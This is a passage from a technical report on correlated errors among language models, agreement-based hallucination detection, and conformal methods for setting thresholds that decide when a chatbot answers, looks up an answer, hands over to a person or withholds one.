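A second model helps only when it does not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure excludes cases in which Llama repeated the mistake in most but not all of its samples.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option much more often than random choices would. On the first leaderboard, which had 71 models and questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time on average, against a third for random choices. On the second, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.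 Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The two results differ partly because Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's errors, including those on questions the other model got right. Suppose a second model correctly answers 75% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of the rest. The rate of shared errors would be 60% by the first method and 15% by the second. The leaderboards' multiple-choice format also made matches more likely.

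Newer models still share confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions. Given how often each model picked each letter, chance would produce about five matches. On questions both models got wrong, GPT-4.1 matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be due to chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, but Ding notes that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

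#### Which errors models share

How often models share an error depends on the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined model-written code that used nonexistent parts of the Rust programming language or its libraries. Of the invented modules (named collections of code), 55% were produced by more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to make similar mistakes about modules, and that the other errors depend more on the context.

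Liu measured how often all four models in a panel gave the same wrong answer, an error that no method based on their agreement could detect. This happened on none of the 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The GPQA figure is slightly too high because two of the six answers counted as wrong were right.

Models' errors can be even more alike when they make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable, but this doesn't explain why the models' errors were so much more alike than people's.

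#### A different family or a better model

The usual advice is to choose a second model from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. They measured false agreement, which is the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

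false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models in the same family using one type of probe. They then both accept 9.8% of false claims, so the second model catches about half of the first one's errors. If the second model comes from another family and the correlation falls to 0.26, their average across families, it catches 59% of those errors. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, it catches 68% of them.

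In the tests, using a second model from a different family had little effect on false agreement. The rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one type of probe, and 8.4% within and 8.9% across with another. The second model's accuracy deserves at least as much attention as its family.

#### When every model fails

Adding more models cannot help with questions that all of them get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 5.2% of the 330 MATH-500 questions that all of them had attempted, so no program that chose one of their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% is only a rough estimate because it is based on 17 questions. When Chen asked GPQA questions without answer options, every model failed on 12.7% of them.

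All the models fail on the same question more often than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model based on those correlations predicted a rate of 2.1%, less than half the actual rate. An organisation that wants to know what a group of models can achieve should therefore test them on its own questions and count how many they all get wrong.

### What can expose a repeated error

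Selection still removes many errors that vary between samples, as the gains on mathematics problems and biographies showed. A program can correct the remaining errors only by changing the conditions under which the model answers or by using evidence from another source.

#### Asking in another way

Experiments by Kim, Gal and colleagues showed that rewording a question can stop a chatbot from repeating the same wrong answer. But the right answer usually remained rare, so rewording is better at revealing the chatbot's uncertainty than at making the right answer the majority.

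Ding's results show that some errors can persist across repeated sampling and differently worded prompts. In the main part of the study, 53 people on a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each of their questions. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for everyone who asked. Only two or three people asked each question on average, so this was a limited test of rewording the prompt.

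Ding gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions, with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini, so some of the apparent confidence had come from the position of an option. Shuffling exposed this, but accuracy fell from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini.

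Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the answers. With GPT-4.1 mini, it reduced the error rate among high-agreement GPQA answers from 39% to 28%.

A program can also ask models about the opposite claim. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both, they must share an error, and the program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. Across tests, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It cannot expose a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those two answers are consistent.

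#### Asking another model

Other models can improve the choice as well as detect errors, as Liu's cross-model selection did on competition mathematics.

An equal vote among models of different quality can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) combined the answers of seven models to 555 multiple-choice questions. The most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, while the best model scored 95.3%. Because the models' errors were correlated, the seven were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent models. For 99.8% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

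Nee and colleagues then weighted each model's vote by its accuracy on other questions, with separate weights for each subject. Accuracy rose to 96.2%, slightly above the best model's. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found a similar benefit in forecasting, where learned weights for 15 models beat both simple averaging and each individual model. Both methods need questions with known answers to set the weights.

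#### Looking the answer up

A retrieved document can expose an error even when every sample and every model repeats it. The best evidence for this comes from SelfCheckGPT, whose scores matched human ratings more closely when it compared answers with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of with other samples. That test covered all kinds of inaccuracy, so it does not show how many of these repeated errors a document would expose.

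Checking the candidates against a document would be enough in the modem example, because two of them were right. In the "Goldfinger" example, the check could only reject all ten, so the program would have to give the model the document and sample new answers.

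## What can be guaranteed and when to withhold an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who the mayor of a town is. The mayor was Ruiz when the model's training data ended in March, and all ten sampled answers are "Ruiz". These answers are all correct if Ruiz is still in office, but all wrong if Okafor took over in May. The question, the model and the ten answers are the same in both cases, so a selector with no other information will make the same choice in both.

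### Why the samples alone cannot guarantee truth

The example rules out a general guarantee, even for a program that can choose at random or write its own answer. Suppose the program answers "Ruiz" with probability *r*. It is then right with probability *r* if Ruiz is still mayor, and with probability at most 1 − *r* if Okafor is. In at least one of these cases, therefore, its chance of being right is 50% or less. To avoid false answers in both cases, the program would have to withhold its answer every time.

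Better scoring does not solve the problem, because entailment scores, token probabilities and the chatbot's ratings of its own answers all come from the same model and the same question. They stay the same when a new mayor takes office. Other models help only if their training data is more recent. A current page from the town council would help, because its contents depend on who is mayor.

The same argument applies to facts that never change if the training data has them wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats agreement among samples from one model as weaker evidence than agreement with a well-sourced outside record.

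Drawing more answers doesn't help either. The table gives the chance that a majority vote is right when a question has two possible answers and the draws are independent.

| Answers drawn | Each draw is right 60% of the time | Each draw is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With five draws, the vote succeeds if three, four or five of them are right. If each draw has a 60% chance of being right, the probability of this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 0.68. As the number of draws grows, the vote becomes more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true.

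Any guarantee requires something besides the samples, such as an assumption about how models make mistakes or a set of questions with known answers.

### A bound that depends on how models err

Fang and colleagues analyze HUMBR, Meta's system for picking the most typical candidate answer. They prove that right answers score higher on average than wrong ones if hallucinations are "sparse", meaning that right answers resemble one another and each wrong answer resembles no other answer.

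A short calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Let *H* be the similarity of two answers that agree and *L* the similarity of two that do not. If a share *c* of the samples is right and a share *h* gives the most common wrong answer, the right answer's expected score is higher by

(c − h) × (H − L)

When hallucinations are sparse, *h* is close to 0 and the method selects the right answer, however rare it is. But the proof assumes that errors don't repeat. If 30% of the samples are right and 50% make the same mistake, the method selects the mistake.

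#### The chance that wrong answers reach the threshold

HUMBR shows an answer only if the candidates agree enough, so Fang and colleagues also calculate how often wrong answers could reach that level of agreement. In their calculation, each model has its own error rate for the question, drawn at random from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Each of the model's *M* answers is then wrong with that probability. The number of wrong answers from one model, *Z*, follows a beta-binomial distribution:

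P(Z = z) = C(M, z) × B(z + a, M − z + b) / B(a, b)

where a = μ(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1)

C(M, z) is the number of ways to pick *z* answers out of *M*, and B is the beta function. The average error rate is μ, and ρ is the correlation between errors in answers from the same model. The system fails if the share of wrong answers across all the models reaches a threshold, τ. This criterion is pessimistic because it treats all wrong answers as agreeing with one another.

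In Fang and colleagues' example, four models give four answers each, with an error rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.7, so the system fails if at least 12 of the 16 answers are wrong. The chance of that is about 1.2 in a billion if all 16 answers are independent, but about 2 in 10,000 if answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The difference is so large because this correlation raises the chance that a model gets all four answers wrong from 0.01% to 3%. In over two-fifths of the failures with correlated answers, three models get every answer wrong and the fourth gets every answer right.

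The paper prints rounder figures for the same example, about 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, which understate the effect of correlation.

#### The simpler formula

Fang and colleagues also give an approximation that is easier to use when planning a system:

failure rate ≤ exp(−2N(τ − μ)²)

Here *N* is the effective number of answers from the earlier formula. In the example *N* is 6.4, which gives a limit of about 1%, some 50 times the exact figure. The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent draws, so using an effective number for *N* makes it an approximation rather than a proven limit.

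Solving for *M* gives the number of answers that each of *K* models must supply to keep the failure rate below a target, ε:

M ≥ (1 − ρ) ln(1/ε) / (2K(τ − μ)² − ρ ln(1/ε))

For a target of 1 in 10,000, the denominator of this fraction is negative in the example, so no number of answers is enough. Even unlimited answers from four models would lower the limit only to about 0.3%. The target becomes reachable with seven models giving 11 answers each. With eight models, four answers each are enough, which reduces the total from 77 answers to 32.

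Fang and colleagues write that their optimisation gave four models with four answers each for this same target. They presumably used other values, because the exact sum falls to about 1 in 20,000 at the deployed threshold of 0.8.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats errors by different models as independent. If all four models give the same wrong answer on 2% of questions, the system will fail on at least about 2%, which is 100 times the rate given by the exact sum. The 2% figure is realistic for hard science questions, because Liu's panel of four models shared a wrong answer on 2% of GPQA questions after correction for marking errors.

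The threshold in the calculation is also a share of the answers, whereas the one in Meta's system is an average similarity, with a weight of 0.65 on embeddings and 0.35 on a measure of shared wording called ROUGE-L. "The tower opened in 1889" and "The tower opened in 1887" share four of their five words, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.8. If their embeddings had a similarity of 0.95, the combined score would be about 0.90. Sixteen answers that each give a different year could therefore clear the 0.8 threshold.

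The bound is still useful for comparing designs, but it does not support telling a user that the system fails once in 10,000 questions.

### Setting a threshold from questions with known answers

An organisation can measure its chatbot's error rate instead of assuming one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use marked examples to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The procedure has four steps.

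1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, similar to those that users will ask. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the complete system on each question: sample the candidates, choose one and record its agreement score.
3. Mark each chosen answer right or wrong.
4. Take the lowest threshold for which (W + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α. *W* is the number of wrong answers that the system would show at that threshold, and α is the highest acceptable rate.

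With 500 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may show up to 24 wrong answers. The calculation adds 1 to the number of wrong answers, counting the next question as an error in advance. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, because that one added error already puts the rate above 5%.

The general method scores each candidate answer by the number of other samples that match it, as judged by a language model that also sees the question. The program shows the candidate with the most matches, so the method selects an answer as well as deciding when to abstain. The experiments used a simpler version that compared Gemini Pro's greedy answer with ten samples drawn at a temperature of 0.9.

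#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Questions drawn independently from the same stream meet this condition. The new question is then no more likely to be hard than any other, so the system's record on the calibration set is a fair guide to its performance on the new question.

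The guarantee described below applies to the average error rate across all questions. Suppose 90% of questions are about settled facts and 10% are about current affairs, and the chatbot gets 2% of the first group wrong and 32% of the second. The overall error rate is 5%, so a 5% guarantee holds, but it is little use to someone who asks only about current affairs. The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that any single answer is wrong.

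The assumption can fail for questions about the town's mayor. If the organisation marked its calibration answers in April, it would have marked "Ruiz" correct. After the handover in May, questions about the mayor differ from the earlier ones, so the guarantee no longer covers them.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. An organisation that happens to collect easy questions will set its threshold too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested stricter versions, which keep the error rate within the limit for all but 5% of calibration sets. With large calibration sets, the best of these withheld about as many answers as the basic method.

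#### How it worked in tests

One of the two datasets, Temporal Sequences, asks when a person could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them during the day. With 3,200 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the program that counted matching samples withheld 11% of its answers and showed wrong answers on 6.5% of questions. A program that used the log-probability of the greedy answer withheld 22% and showed wrong answers on 8.4%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two kinds of score performed about equally.

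Small calibration sets gave erratic results. With 15 questions, the formula allowed no wrong answers, and the match-counting program withheld 58% of its answers on average. With 20 questions, the formula allowed one wrong answer, and the average share withheld fell to 14%.

Marking errors weaken the guarantee further. On 100 answers from Temporal Sequences, a rule that counted words shared with the reference answer marked 13 incorrectly, while a language model marked four incorrectly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply the same formula to the language model's four mistakes, (4 + 1)/101, and conclude that the true error rate could be about 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. When the language model does the marking, a measured limit of 5% therefore supports a limit of only about 10% on the true error rate.

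### Errors among the answers that users see

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. With a 5% limit, a system that answers only a fifth of its questions could be wrong in a quarter of the answers it gives. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among answers given is more useful, because users can see whether they received an answer.

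The error rate among the answers shown is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose a system shows ten answers, one of them wrong. If a stricter threshold removes five right answers, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the standard conformal proof does not apply here, since it requires that the measured loss never rise as the threshold gets stricter.

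Researchers have found several ways around this, each with a weaker or more complicated guarantee. The method in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration* reaches its target only as the calibration set becomes very large. *COIN* (2025) calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate among the answers given, and can keep the true rate below the target with, for example, 99% confidence. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a guarantee that works with calibration sets of limited size, but it again holds on average over both calibration sets and future questions.

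Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule. If *c* of the *n* calibration answers are right, their lower limit for the share of shown answers that are right is

(share of right answers kept) / (share of all answers kept + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Suppose 600 of 1,000 calibration answers are right, and a threshold keeps half of all the answers but three quarters of the right ones. The limit is then 0.75/0.501 × 0.6, or about 90%. The formula uses *c*/*n*, the share of calibration answers that are right, as the exact chance that the next answer is right, but this share is only an estimate. Its margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and about 10 with 100. In tests on six datasets, the answers the method showed were right 75% of the time on average, the best result of the methods compared.

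### A threshold worked through

Suppose an organisation makes this choice using 1,000 marked questions, drawing ten answers to each. The score is the number of those ten answers that agree with the chosen one, including itself.

| Show the answer if at least | Answers shown (coverage) | Wrong answers shown | Errors among answers shown | Errors among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 agree | 1,000 (100%) | 300 | 30% | 30% |
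| 5 of 10 agree | 800 (80%) | 160 | 20% | 16% |
| 7 of 10 agree | 650 (65%) | 91 | 14% | 9.1% |
| 9 of 10 agree | 500 (50%) | 45 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 10 of 10 agree | 400 (40%) | 32 | 8% | 3.2% |

If the organisation wants wrong answers on no more than 5% of all questions, it should require nine of the ten sampled answers to agree, since (45 + 1)/1,001 is 4.6%. But 9% of the answers that users see will still be wrong. If it wants no more than 5% of the answers users see to be wrong, no threshold is strict enough, because even among the 400 unanimous answers, 32 (8%) are repeated errors. It would need better candidate answers or outside evidence.

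The 9% figure is also only an estimate. With 45 errors in 500 answers, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 11% if the organisation chose the threshold in advance. If it tried all five thresholds on the same questions, it would have to divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among them, which raises the limit to about 12%.

Withholding also loses correct answers. A system that says "I don't know" below the threshold of nine blocks 255 wrong answers and 245 right ones, so nearly half of the answers it withholds are correct.

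The best threshold depends on how costly a mistake is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. Showing an answer that is right with probability *p* is then worthwhile if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake does 19 times as much harm, *p* has to exceed 95%. An agreement score of 0.9 does not mean that *p* is 90%. In the table, 87 of the 100 answers with exactly nine in agreement were right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) similarly treats its threshold as a practical setting, not a calibrated probability, and recommends reporting accuracy among the answers given, coverage and the rate of wrong answers together.

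#### Coverage with a real panel

Liu measured the same trade-off with a panel of four models that each answered once.

| Test set | Accuracy if the panel always answers | Unanimous: coverage / accuracy | At least three agree: coverage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% / 99.5% | 94.2% / 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% / 92.5% | 71.8% / 88.8% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% / 76.9% | 31.3% / 69.4% |
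| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% / 70.2% | 77.7% / 55.9% |

On MATH-500, requiring all four models to agree removes nearly all the errors and reduces coverage by 15%. On GPQA, the panel is unanimous on only 26 questions and wrong on six of those, or four if the marking is corrected. The same rule produces an error rate of 0.5% on MATH-500 and at least 15% on GPQA, so a threshold that works for mathematics is a poor guide to how the system will do on science.

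Very good results on a small number of questions can be partly luck. On the two AIME competition sets, all 16 unanimous answers were right. A system with a true error rate of 17% would still get 16 in a row right about one time in 20.

#### Thresholds and trained abstention

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares this with a confidence threshold applied outside the model. Training fixes the balance between coverage and errors, while an operator can change an outside threshold at any time. At equal coverage, a trained model called TruthRL made fewer errors than its starting model with a threshold. With the strongest confidence scores, though, all of that advantage came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. For a system that already selects among samples,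 an outside threshold is more flexible, and the operator can still switch to a better-trained model.

### What to do instead of answering

A chatbot has more options than showing an answer or declining. The table sets out five actions and the cases they suit.

| Action | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The score clears the threshold, and the calibration set included questions of this kind | All ten samples say that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 |
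| Answer with a warning | The score is somewhat lower, a mistake would do little harm, and the user can check | Seven of ten samples agree on the year a film came out |
| Look it up | The fact may have changed or the samples conflict, and a reliable source exists | The user asks who the mayor is |
| Hand over to a person | A mistake would be costly, and the sources are missing or conflict | The samples disagree about what a regulation requires |
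| Decline | There is no source or person to consult, or the question has no answer | The user asks for a private person's birthday |

#### Check the question first

The program should check the type of question before using the agreement score. Ten samples can all give the same outdated answer to a question about office-holders, prices or laws, so the program should look up the current answer even when the samples are unanimous.

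Questions with false premises also need a separate check. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters on real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Confidence scores based on token probabilities were nearly useless for telling the two halves apart (AUROC 0.49 to 0.58). Asking the models to check the premise before answering was also unreliable, because they challenged sound premises almost as often as false ones.

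Probes of the models' internal states did better, at 0.69 to 0.78. Wagner then set two thresholds, one for whether a question had an answer and one for whether the model's answer was right. On a different set of questions, this let an 8-billion-parameter model keep 75% of its correct answers while meeting separate limits on both kinds of failure. A single confidence threshold kept only 31%. The limit on wrong answers was a loose 50%, because the model was right on only 42% of the answerable questions. Wagner did not test agreement between samples, but that method would also fail when every sample relies on the same false premise.

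#### Warnings that help the user

A warning should make clear which fact is in doubt so that the user can check it. "Seven of ten attempts gave 1994 and three gave 1995" does this accurately. "70% confident" is misleading unless calibration has shown that such answers are right 70% of the time. In the invented example, answers with a score of seven or eight were right about 69% of the time, but that match is a coincidence and would have to be checked for any real system.

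In a long answer, a general warning is less useful than one attached to a particular name or date. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. With Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. The probe needs no extra samples, so a program could use it to stop a bad answer early or mark doubtful details. A language model with web search produced the training labels. In a test, it found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details.

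#### Looking up and handing over

A lookup produces new evidence and often a new answer, so the threshold set for sampled answers does not apply to looked-up answers. The organisation has to measure their accuracy separately, including cases where the search finds an outdated or irrelevant page. If the page supports one of the existing candidates, the program can show that candidate; otherwise, the model needs to answer again with the page in its prompt.

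The program can reuse the score that selected an answer to decide whether to hand the question over to a person. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) use the expected risk of the best answer to decide whether a model should answer, abstain or defer to a human expert. They evaluate abstention by ranking a batch of questions and keeping the best-scoring fraction. A live chatbot has to decide on each question as it arrives, so it needs a fixed threshold.

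The number of reviewers also limits how high that threshold can be. In the invented example, requiring nine of ten sampled answers to agree leaves 500 of every 1,000 questions without an answer. If lookups settle 400 of them, reviewers still have to handle 100. If they can handle only 50, the organisation must improve its lookups or decline more questions. Lowering the threshold would also shorten the queue, but would give users more wrong answers.

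#### HalluCounter's least contradicted answer

HalluCounter recommends the least contradicted answer even when its verdict is "hallucinated". Urlana and colleagues present this as an advantage because the user still gets the best available response.

Showing the highest-scoring answer without the verdict is a poor default for a public chatbot. The answer may have scored well only because it is vague or is the model's most common mistake, and the user would have no reason to doubt it.

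Withholding all of these answers, however, would reduce coverage to 48% on the *Jeopardy!* clues and 34% on the Kaggle questions in HalluCounter's human-labelled tests, and some of the withheld answers would be right.

The least contradicted answer is more useful as a starting point for further checking than as a reply. A program can use it as a search query, or pass it to a reviewer with the verdict and the competing answers. If the program shows it to a user, it should put the warning in the same message, not in a separate confidence score. HalluCounter's own score would mislead the user, because it can be 100% for an answer that the classifier has labelled "hallucinated".

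HalluCounter's cut-off of one half is also fixed rather than set from measured error rates. An organisation could keep the classifier and calibrate the cut-off by recording the share of samples labelled accurate for each marked question, then applying the four conformal steps to that share.

### When to set the threshold again

A threshold applies only to the system that produced the calibration scores. A new chatbot model, prompt, temperature, number of samples, NLI model or selection rule can change what a score of nine out of ten means. Even changing from ten samples to five matters, because five matching answers are weaker evidence than ten. Companies that use another provider's model also need to watch for unannounced updates, which can change the answers.

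The questions can change too. A general-knowledge chatbot may start to attract medical questions, or a news event may prompt many questions about facts newer than the training data. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its threshold on separate data in the usual way, but explicitly does not claim that the resulting error rate will hold when the questions shift. If one type of question becomes common or particularly risky, giving it its own calibration set and threshold is safer.

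A few hundred marked questions are often enough to recalibrate. When Liu predicted a panel's accuracy from its measured error patterns, 500 mathematics problems gave a 90% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, while 198 science questions gave one of nearly 5. Calibration questions also go out of date, so someone has to check their reference answers before reusing them.

Between recalibrations, an organisation can check a random sample of the answers it has shown for errors. If the expected error rate is 9%, a sample of 100 should contain about nine errors. Chance alone would produce 15 or more only about 3% of the time, so it is reasonable to investigate at that point. If the true error rate had doubled to 18%, a sample of 100 would contain at least 15 errors about four times in five.

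The sample should also include some withheld answers. If many of them are right, it may be possible to lower the threshold, which reviewers could not learn from checking only the shown answers. Reviewers should choose the sample at random rather than rely on user complaints, because users are least likely to complain about a false answer that sounds right.
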